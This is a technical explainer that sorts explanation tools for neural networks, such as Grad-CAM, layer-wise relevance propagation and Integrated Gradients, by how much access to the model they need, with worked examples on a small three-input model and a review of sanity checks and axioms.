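# White-box, grey-box and black-box explanation tools, and why access to gradients divides them

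## What an explanation tool may see of a model

An explanation tool takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and reports which parts of the input mattered to the model's output. Given a photograph that a model has labelled "ladybug", it marks the pixels the label depended on. People use these reports to decide how far to trust an output and to look for faults. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation that makes no sense may be a sign that the model is faulty.

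Many of the best-known explanation tools date from 2016 to 2018. They differ in how they work and in what access to the model they need. Some read values from inside the model. Others need the gradient, a list of numbers that somebody who holds the model can compute and pass on. Others send inputs to the model and use only its outputs. Because many models are proprietary, these requirements determine which tools a person can run. Chockler and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot analyse a network's internal layers, particularly in health care.

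### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bus", "starfish" or "ladybug". To a computer the image is an array of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side, a common size for these models, holds 150,528 of them, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier passes the numbers through a chain of layers. In a typical layer each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights that training has fixed, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (replacing a negative total with zero, for example) and passes the result on. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, writes the whole classifier as nested functions. Leaving out the weights, that is

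y = f_L( … f_2( f_1(I) ) … ),

where I is the image, f_1 is the first layer, f_L is the last and y is a list with one number for each class.

An activation is the value that a unit in an internal layer takes for a given image. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), activations in the first layer typically represent edges at particular places and angles, those in the second represent small arrangements of edges, and those in later layers represent parts of familiar objects and then objects. The network learns these features during training and no engineer designs them, so a list of activations comes with no explanation of what they mean.

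A classifier's last layer gives each class a number, called its score. Most classifiers convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and "score" here means the number before or after that conversion. The class with the highest score is the label, or top-1 class. The model's operator chooses whether a program that uses the classifier receives all the scores, the few highest ones or only the label.

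### A model small enough to work by hand

A model with three inputs has all of these parts. Call the inputs a, b and c, let each lie between 0 and 1, and let the score for the class "yes" be

S = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − b).

The model has a single internal unit with activation h = max(0, 1 − 2a − b), where max(0, x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The score is S = 1 − h, and the label is "yes" when S is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise. The third input, c, does not appear in the formula, so it has no effect.

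Suppose someone wants to explain the output at a = b = c = 1. Here 1 − 2a − b is −2, so h is 0, S is 1 and the label is "yes". Many tools compare the input with a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there". For a photograph, the baseline might be a black or blurred image. For the three-input model, it is a = b = c = 0, where h is 1, S is 0 and the label is "no". S rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, and the tool has to divide the credit for that rise among a, b and c.

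Anyone who can read the formula knows that c should get none of the credit for the score. Dividing the credit between a and b is harder, because setting either one to 1 gives a score of 1 even when the other is 0. The formula doesn't determine one correct division, and different tools divide the credit differently.

### The gradient and the backward pass

The gradient is the list of rates at which a score changes when each input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the three-input model, S is 0.6 when a = b = 0.2 and c = 1. Raising a by 0.01 lifts S to 0.62, a rate of 2. Raising b by 0.01 lifts S to 0.61, a rate of 1. Raising or lowering c does not change S, so the gradient at this point is (2, 1, 0).

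Nudging the inputs one at a time takes an extra run of the model for every input value, so three runs here and 150,528 for the photograph. A single backward pass produces the whole list. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) describes the method. Software breaks the model's computation into elementary operations whose rates of change are known. It runs the model forward to get the output, then works back from output to input with the chain rule, which multiplies the rates of successive steps.

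In the three-input model, write z for 1 − 2a − b. The calculation at a = b = 0.2 then goes as follows:

1. The forward run gives z = 0.4, h = 0.4 and S = 0.6.
2. S falls by one unit for each unit that h rises, a rate of −1.
3. While z is positive, h moves exactly as z does, a rate of 1.
4. z changes at a rate of −2 with a, −1 with b and 0 with c.
5. Multiplying back along the chain gives (−1)(1)(−2) = 2 for a, (−1)(1)(−1) = 1 for b and 0 for c.

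The sweep saves work by computing the product (−1)(1), which all three inputs share, only once. For a model with n inputs and one output, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) compares one backward pass with n passes of the alternative that works from input to output. The backward pass needs more memory, since the storage can grow in proportion to the number of operations in the model. Machine-learning engineers know the method as backpropagation and use it constantly in training, where the rates concern the model's weights instead of its inputs. Anyone who has a neural network will usually already have the software to compute its gradient.

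The backward sweep can also stop at an internal layer, where it gives the rates at which the score changes with that layer's activations. Some explanation tools use these rates instead of the rates at the input.

A person who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot run a backward pass, because it uses the operations inside the model and the values from the forward pass. But the resulting gradient is a list of numbers, so the model's owner could compute it privately and share it without sharing the layers, though the list may still reveal something about the model.

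The gradient describes only the effect of small changes around one input. At a = b = c = 1, z is −2, and a slight change in z leaves h at zero. All three entries of the gradient are therefore zero, even though a and b account for the entire score.

### Explaining one output after the fact

Chockler and colleagues describe their tool as local and post hoc, and both terms apply to every tool discussed here. A local explanation covers one image, whereas a global explanation covers a whole class. A post hoc tool explains a finished model that was not designed to be explainable. Akhtar contrasts these tools with "ante-hoc" methods, whose developers build interpretable parts into the model or train an explaining module along with it.

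Akhtar formally defines the job of a post hoc tool as taking a fixed model and an image and returning an ordered list of weights, one for every pixel. The same idea applies to inputs other than images. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of explanation tools on tables of credit, criminal-justice and medical records, uses the term "local feature attribution". In these tables, a feature is one entry in a person's record, such as age or income, and the attribution is the number that a tool assigns to it.

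A heat map shows the attributions of an image's pixels, drawn over the picture with hotter colours for higher values. Researchers also speak of saliency maps and attribution maps, which Akhtar treats as synonyms. In one example from Chockler and colleagues, a classifier labels a photograph "bus" even though a person is standing in front of the bus. The highest values in their map are around the rear tyre.

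That map does not outline the bus, but this is not a flaw. A heat map is meant to show the information that one model used for one output, which may differ from what a person would have looked at. A map that neatly outlines the object may please the viewer and still misrepresent how the model produced its output.

The numbers in maps from different tools may not be comparable. Chockler and colleagues observe that the established tools use different definitions of an explanation. LIME, for instance, fits a simple stand-in model around the input and colours the image by that model's weights, while GradientSHAP produces a map with both positive and negative values.

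### Three degrees of access

Chockler and colleagues sort explanation tools by what the tools must be able to see:

- A white-box tool has free access to any layer of the model.
- A grey-box tool has access to discretionary information, such as the gradient.
- A black-box tool has no access at all to the model's architecture, gradients or internals.

"Discretionary" means that the owner chooses whether to expose the classifier's gradient, since the classifier works without exposing it.

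Grad-CAM (2017) is a white-box tool because it combines the activations of a late internal layer with the gradient of a class score. Integrated Gradients (2017) is a grey-box tool because it requires the model's output and the gradient at the input, but no access to the layers in between. RISE (2018) is a black-box tool because it hides random parts of the image and uses only the model's scores for the altered images.

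The boundaries between these categories are not entirely sharp. A model's owner could choose to release the gradient and the activations of one layer, and Grad-CAM would need little more. Releasing scores is also optional. Chockler and colleagues write that a proprietary system need not expose anything beyond the top-1 class, yet they count RISE, which uses scores, as black-box. The most natural reading is that they consider a score part of the model's output, but not a gradient.

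Some black-box tools need a model's scores, while others need only the label. *ICX360* (2025), which presents a toolkit for explaining the outputs of language models, makes a similar distinction. It calls access "truly black-box" when the model returns only text and "dark-grey-box" when the model also returns the probabilities of the output words or the raw scores behind them.

### The same words with other boundaries

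The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes tests by how much the tester knows of a program's internal structure. *Black box testing* assumes no knowledge, *focused testing*, another name for grey-box testing, assumes some, and *White Box Testing* assumes explicit and substantial knowledge. Black-box and white-box testing were in textbooks by 1979, when Glenford Myers published *The Art of Software Testing*. According to a review by Faught (2002), the book covers black-box test design and white-box design based on code coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests exercise.

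"Some knowledge" is a loose phrase, and AI researchers interpret it in quite different ways. Some use no middle category. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) divides tools into white-box ones, which need access to the underlying model, and black-box ones, which use only its interface. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether each tool needs "white-box access", and they give gradients as their example. Integrated Gradients therefore counts as a white-box tool.

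Researchers who write about audits keep a grey-box category but define it differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe grey-box access as limited access to a system's inner workings. Their examples are activations, input embeddings (the numbers into which a model first converts its input) and the probabilities from which a language model samples its words. They list gradients only under white-box access, together with the weights and the ability to train the model further. Chockler and colleagues use the opposite order, treating access to the gradient as a smaller disclosure than access to the layers.

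The audit scheme is inconsistent about activations. They appear in its definitions of both grey-box and white-box access, but according to its table of techniques, grey-box auditors cannot use any technique that depends on weights or activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definitions and cites Casper and colleagues for them. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weak evidence of a wider consensus.

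Other papers define grey-box access more narrowly or use the term for something else. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) uses "gray box" for access in which a provider returns some additional information with the output, such as the output's probability. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) covers investigations after something has gone wrong. Its typical grey-box investigator is a company that has deployed another firm's model and holds the logs, the prompts and the records of what the system did, but not the model's internals. Such a company could have plenty of evidence about an incident and still be unable to run Integrated Gradients.

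| Source | Activations | Gradient | Probabilities returned with the output | What "grey-box" covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and colleagues | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box, judging by where RISE falls | Information that the owner may choose to reveal |
| Agarwal and colleagues | White-box | White-box | Not white-box | No such category |
| *ICX360* | White-box for attention scores, the only internal values it discusses | White-box | "Dark-grey-box", a part of black-box | Probabilities or raw scores of output words |
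| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box and white-box | White-box | Grey-box | Limited access to inner workings |
| Charnock and colleagues | Grey-box and white-box | White-box | Grey-box | Limited access to inner workings |
| Dobriban | Not specified | Not specified | Grey-box | Additional information returned with the output |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | White-box | Not specified | Not specified | Logs, prompts and records of the deployed system |

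These differences mostly follow from what each group wants to do with a model. Auditors who attack a model to find its weaknesses gain a lot from gradients, so it makes sense for them to class gradients as full access. For someone choosing an explanation tool, it matters more whether the tool needs access to the model's layers or can work from a list of numbers that the owner supplies. Someone offered "grey-box access" can't tell much about it until the owner lists what it includes.

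"White-box" describes a tool's access to a model, but when applied to the model itself, it means that people can easily interpret it. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) uses the term this way, and uses "black-box model" for one that people find hard to interpret, such as a deep neural network, even when they have its full mathematical formulation. In that sense, Grad-CAM is a white-box tool for black-box models. The reverse is also possible. A bank might score loan applications with a short weighted sum that anyone could follow on paper, but keep the weights secret. Applicants would then have only black-box tools for explaining a white-box model.

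From here on, white-box, grey-box and black-box describe tools and have the meanings Chockler and colleagues give them. In the three-input model, a white-box tool can read the activation h, which is 1 at the baseline and 0 at the full input, a = b = c = 1. A grey-box tool cannot read h but can obtain the gradient, which is (2, 1, 0) at the baseline and (0, 0, 0) at the full input. A black-box tool can only make queries, each consisting of an input sent to the model and the output it returns. With c = 1 throughout, a query at a = b = 0.2 returns a score of 0.6 and a query at a = b = 0.1 returns 0.3. If the owner releases only labels, the same two queries return "yes" and "no", and the tool cannot detect that the score drops from 1 at the full input to 0.6 at a = b = 0.2, because the label is "yes" at both.

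## Tools that read internal layers: Grad-CAM and its relatives

Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), and the best-known white-box tools use the information about position that a CNN's convolutional layers preserve. A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image or of the previous layer's output. The activations from one filter form a grid called a feature map. If a filter responds to fur, for example, the high values in its feature map show roughly where the fur is. A late convolutional layer often has hundreds of filters, each with its own feature map. The layers after it combine all the positions into a few class scores, which don't include location, but a tool can recover location from the feature maps.

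### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) works only for CNNs that end in a particular way. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, which appeared at a conference in 2016, used networks whose last convolutional layer feeds a step called global average pooling. This step reduces each feature map to its average, and each class score is a weighted sum of the averages. Since the order of averaging and adding makes no difference, two formulas give the same score:

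S = Σ w_k · mean(A_k) = mean(Σ w_k · A_k)

Here A_k is the k-th feature map and w_k is the weight that connects it to the class. The sum inside the second mean is the CAM heat map, a grid with one value for each position, and the average of those values is exactly the score.

Few networks had this ending, so Zhou and colleagues modified three well-known classifiers, AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet. They replaced the last layers with the pooling step and trained the networks further on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. The share of wrong labels rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its share down to 44.9%. Another drawback is that the heat map explains the altered network, while the person who asked for it may have wanted to understand the original.

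Grad-CAM removed the need to alter anything. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, published in its conference version in 2017, replaced CAM's final-layer weights with averages of a gradient, which a backward pass can supply for almost any CNN. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one.
2. Run the image through the model and record the layer's feature maps.
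3. Run a backward pass from the class score, before its conversion to a probability, and stop at the chosen layer. For each feature map this gives a gradient grid of the same size.
4. Average each gradient grid into a single weight.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results, position by position.
6. Replace negative values with zero.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and draw it over the photograph.

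Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each two cells by two cells, and the score is 2 × the average of map 1 minus 1 × the average of map 2. Raising any cell of map 1 by some amount raises that map's average by a quarter of that amount and the score by half of it. The gradient is therefore 0.5 at every cell of map 1 and, by the same reasoning, −0.25 at every cell of map 2.

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | CAM: 2 × map 1 − 1 × map 2 | Grad-CAM, step 5: 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | Grad-CAM, step 6 |
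|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The values at step 5 are a quarter of CAM's, but this difference disappears when software rescales the map for display. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that the two methods' values differ only by a constant factor in every network that ends the way CAM requires, so CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also works when there are more layers between the feature maps and the score, and for other outputs that have a gradient, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture.

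Step 4 discards information in those deeper networks because the gradient differs from cell to cell. If it were 0.8 at the top left of map 1 and 0.4 at the other three cells, the average would still be 0.5, even though the only active cell has a gradient of 0.8. LayerCAM, one of many later variants, multiplies each activation by its own gradient when that gradient is positive, so it would weight the top-left cell by 0.8.

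Step 6 removes negative values because they tend to mark other classes in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left this step out and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But the step also hides evidence against the class. In the example, the bottom-right cell lowers the score but looks the same as the two empty cells in the final map. Reversing the sign of the gradient produces a map of the regions that count against the class.

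Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to examine a classifier trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. It did well on images from the same search engine as its training data, but its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set and retrained the model, its accuracy rose to 90%.

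Grad-CAM can produce a clear map even for a class to which the model assigns a very low probability. In another experiment, the same researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. The researchers counted this as robustness, but it also means that users have to read the map together with the class's score.

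### Coarse maps and the choice of layer

A Grad-CAM map has only as many cells as the feature maps it comes from. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Enlarging the map makes it smooth without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this low resolution is why maps failed to pick out thin bicycles in one of their tests.

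Earlier layers often have finer grids, but many classes share the edges and small patterns found there. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects less well at progressively earlier layers. In a 200-layer CNN, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the size of the layer's output changed. "Grad-CAM highlighted the ears" is therefore an incomplete statement unless the layer is given. LayerCAM combines maps from several layers to get fine detail from the early ones and class information from the late ones.

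Selvaraju and colleagues proposed their own remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level map from Guided Backpropagation. This older tool runs a backward pass but discards negative values on the way. The combined map is sharp enough to show a cat's stripes, but the randomisation tests described below cast doubt on where that detail comes from.

Vision transformers, which have overtaken CNNs in many visual tasks, do not have the feature maps that Grad-CAM expects. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (Reid and Arandjelović, 2026) explains that these models cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. A mechanism called attention then mixes information between tokens. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224-pixel photograph gives 196 tokens, which a tool can put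 back into a 14-by-14 grid.

Two difficulties remain. First, after the last layer, the model computes the scores only from an extra token, the class token. The gradient for all 196 patch tokens is zero at that point, so Grad-CAM would return a blank map. The user has to choose an earlier point, where the patches can still affect the class token. Second, attention can link distant patches even in the lowest layers, so a patch token may hold information from elsewhere in the image, whereas a unit in an early layer of a CNN depends only on a small neighbourhood.

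A tool also can't explain a classification simply by displaying the attention weights, which set how much each token takes from the others. A token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final class, as Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on CAM-style tools.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

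Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, goes back through every layer instead of stopping at one. It treats the score as "relevance" and splits each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions (activation multiplied by weight). According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which sets out a common framework for such tools, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the share that constant terms absorb.

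In the three-input model S = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − b), setting a = b = 0.2 and c = 1 gives an internal activation h of 0.4 and S = 0.6.

- S is the constant 1 plus a contribution of −0.4 from h, so h receives a relevance of −0.4.
- h is the constant 1 plus −0.4 from a and −0.2 from b, which makes 0.4. Dividing h's relevance in those proportions gives 0.4 to a, 0.2 to b and −1 to the constant.
- c contributed nothing and receives nothing.

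The attributions of a and b add up to the whole score, 0.6. They also equal each input multiplied by its gradient, 0.2 × 2 and 0.2 × 1. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that one basic form of LRP always matches this product in networks with no constant terms and with units that replace negative totals with zero. In such a network, someone with only the gradient at the input could get the same result without reading any layer. The basic rule also shares a weakness with the gradient. At a = b = c = 1, h is zero, so the constant in S takes all the relevance and a and b get none.

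Other rules give different results. A common one passes relevance only along positive contributions, so at a = b = 0.2 it assigns none to a and b, because h's contribution to S is negative. Users commonly choose different rules for different kinds of layer. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used four rules in an experiment on VGG-16: one for the first layer, one for the pooling layers, one for the convolutional layers (with a setting that changed with depth), and one for the final dense layers.

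Vision transformers need additional LRP rules because they repeatedly rescale each token by its own mean and spread, and compute the attention weights from the image itself. Under the standard rules, both steps prevent total relevance from staying constant. *Playing the Network Backward* describes two repairs. Some methods treat the attention weights as fixed numbers and pass relevance only through the values they multiply. Another, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the calculation of the weights. Using LRP therefore requires the activations and weights of every layer, and enough knowledge of the architecture to choose rules for it.

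### Reading layers without a gradient

Grad-CAM needs the gradient only to weight each feature map. Several other tools also use feature maps but calculate the weights differently.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses each feature map as a mask. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, hides the parts of the image where the map is low, runs the model on what remains and bases the map's weight on the resulting class score. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how much the class score changes. In the two-map example, the score is 0 with both maps, −0.5 without map 1 and 0.5 without map 2, so map 1 counts for the class and map 2 counts against it.

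Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM are both slow. According to *CF-CAM* (2025), Ablation-CAM takes k + 1 runs of the model for k feature maps, and Score-CAM also needs a run for each map. Zhou and colleagues gave their altered networks a last convolutional layer with 1,024 feature maps, so either tool would need more than a thousand runs for one image. Grad-CAM needs only one run and a partial backward pass. A variant of Score-CAM called gScoreCAM uses gradients to select the most promising maps and scores only those. Eshghi and colleagues report that this made Score-CAM about eight times faster on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

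Eigen-CAM needs much less computation because it does not use the score. *Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) takes the feature maps of a layer and computes their first principal component, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation among them. The map is therefore the same whichever class the user asks about. In the two-map example, the largest activation is at the bottom right, so Eigen-CAM would mark the one cell that counts against the class. It shows what is prominent in the layer, which may have little to do with the label.

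Recipro-CAM tests one grid position at a time. It keeps that cell in all the feature maps, sets every other cell to zero and runs only the layers that follow. The resulting class score becomes the cell's value in the heat map. In the two-map example, this gives 0.5 at the top left, −0.5 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. These values match Grad-CAM's step 5 exactly because that small network ends in a plain weighted sum.

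Recipro-CAM is the default white-box method for classifiers in OpenVINO, Intel's software for running trained models. No method in OpenVINO's explanation toolkit uses gradients, because the software runs models in an optimised or compiled form. So a user can have the whole model and still have no convenient way to run a backward pass. In white-box mode, the toolkit adds a branch to the model so that it returns a heat map along with its usual output. For a 7 by 7 grid, Recipro-CAM reruns the last part of the model 49 times. That part is usually small, so the total computation is about the same as one run of the model, according to the user guide. RISE, which the toolkit offers in black-box mode, takes 1,000 to 10,000 full runs.

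The method's main weakness, also described in the user guide, is that it tests each position alone and misses joint effects. In the three-input model, for example, a and b would each get the full score of 1 if tested separately. White-box mode can also fail altogether, as it does on the Swin family of transformers, and the toolkit then switches to black-box mode by default.

| Tool | What it reads inside the model | Needs a gradient | Changes activations and reruns the model |
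|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Last convolutional layer and final weights | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | One layer | Yes, at that layer | No |
| LRP | Activations and weights of every layer | No | No |
| Score-CAM | One layer | No | No, it changes the image |
| Ablation-CAM | One layer | No | Yes |
| Eigen-CAM | One layer | No | No |
| Recipro-CAM | One layer | No | Yes |

Access to layers and access to gradients are therefore separate needs, and access to layers can mean only reading activations or also changing them. Score-CAM would work if the model's owner released the feature maps of one layer and answered queries with scores. Recipro-CAM would also need a way to put altered activations back into the model.

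### Randomising the weights as a check

A heat map can look convincing even if it does not depend on what the model has learned, so Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests to check for this dependence. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A tool that depends on what the model has learned should give very different maps in both tests.

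The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, so the fine detail that Guided Grad-CAM adds to Grad-CAM is poor evidence of what a model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing tools with an edge detector, a simple image-processing program that uses no model, and found that it produces strikingly similar pictures. Grad-CAM did not do well on every measure. Its maps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, stayed about as close to the originals on an index of structural similarity as those of the two tools that failed.

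Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. Whether the tools pass therefore depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs, and Binder and colleagues cite later work in which Integrated Gradients passes when it does. Both tools multiply by the input values, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this multiplication carries the input's patterns into the map whatever the weights are. They also found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

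Binder and colleagues agree that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights, but they argue that the test cannot rank tools. A map of random noise gets an excellent result, because two noise maps never resemble each other. Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM passes the test, which rules out the worst failure but is little evidence of how good its maps are. The test's ranking also conflicted with the results of another kind of test, in which Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each tool had marked and measured how the score changed. In that second test, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

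Part of their explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. The argument is sound for partly randomised networks, but it does not cover the last stage of the original test, where no trained layer remained and the Guided Backpropagation maps still did not change.

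*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the test on a vision transformer and examined both the finished maps and the routes that relevance takes through the layers. With all the weights randomised, maps from one form of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, where zero would mean no relation. The routes, however, had changed about as much as the measure allows for random networks. The method's internal calculation depended on the trained weights, but much of that dependence disappeared when the method summed the routes into one value per pixel.

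## Tools that need the gradient at the input: Integrated Gradients and its relatives

A person who cannot read a model's layers can still explain a score if the model's owner supplies the gradient at the input. Some tools use only the gradient at the input itself, while others combine gradients taken at many altered versions of the input.

### The plain input gradient

The simplest tool displays the gradient as a heat map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify this by starting from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates its score for images very close to a given image I₀:

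S(I) ≈ w · I + constant, where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

The gradient therefore takes the place of the weights. For a colour photograph, the gradient has three entries per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass.

These maps contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 ImageNet competition, although their network had learned only from labels. With five guesses per image, they got 46.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training included the objects' locations.

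The three-input model, S = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − b), shows the main weakness of the plain gradient. At a = b = c = 1 the score has levelled off, or saturated, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0) and the map is blank. Multiplying each entry by its input value still gives zeros. In a real network, saturation may leave a misleading map instead of a blank one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that saturation made gradients focus on irrelevant features, for example in a photograph of a fireboat.

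### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the line passes through steadily brighter copies of the photograph.

Each short step along the path changes the score by approximately the sum, over all the inputs, of the gradient entry times the change in that input. The tool credits each input with its own term in that sum. Adding up the credits over the whole path gives the attribution of input i:

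IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the path covered. At each step, the credits add up to the change in the score, so the attributions add up to the total change, S(x) − S(x′).

In the three-input model, with a baseline of a = b = c = 0 and an input of a = b = c = 1, all three values equal α along the path:

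1. The internal sum 1 − 2a − b becomes 1 − 3α, which is positive until α reaches 1/3.
2. The gradient is (2, 1, 0) for that first third of the path and (0, 0, 0) afterwards.
3. The average gradient over the path is (2/3, 1/3, 0).
4. Each input changes by 1, so the attributions are also 2/3 for a, 1/3 for b and 0 for c. They add up to 1, the full rise in the score.

Software cannot usually solve the integral exactly for a large network, so it takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

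IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂S/∂x_i, where the sum runs over k = 1, …, m and each gradient is taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).

| Number of points, m | Points with a nonzero gradient | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Exact integral | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

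Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* that the formula reduces to the gradient times the input with one point and a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in score and adding points if they differ too much.

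They also used the tool to find faults in models. In a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, the word "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry model, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

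### The axioms and what they settle

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their tool from axioms, properties that they think any attribution should have. They had found no experimental test that could separate a fault in the tool from a fault in the model or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural images. Their main axioms are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. A second part requires that a feature with no effect on the function, such as c, receives zero.
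- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions must be the same.
- **Completeness.** The attributions must add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline.

The plain gradient fails the first part of sensitivity because of saturation. But it satisfies implementation invariance, since a function's gradient does not depend on how the function is programmed.

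Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can fail implementation invariance. The three-input model's score can also be written as

S = max(0, 2a + b) − max(0, 2a + b − 1).

This second network has two internal units instead of one, but it gives the same score for every allowed input. At a = b = 0.2, the LRP rule that follows only positive contributions gives a and b nothing in the first network, but 0.4 and 0.2 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 0.4 and 0.2 in both. LRP's basic rule also happens to give the same attributions in both networks, so the problem depends on the rule. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), implementation invariance prevents details such as the architecture from influencing the attributions. That could be a drawback for someone who wants to know how a network works inside.

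The axioms do not by themselves require a straight path. In the three-input model, a path can raise a to 1 before b or b before a, and whichever input rises first gets all the credit. Both paths satisfy the three axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add a symmetry requirement that two inputs with the same role in the function and the same values receive the same attribution. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always ensures this.

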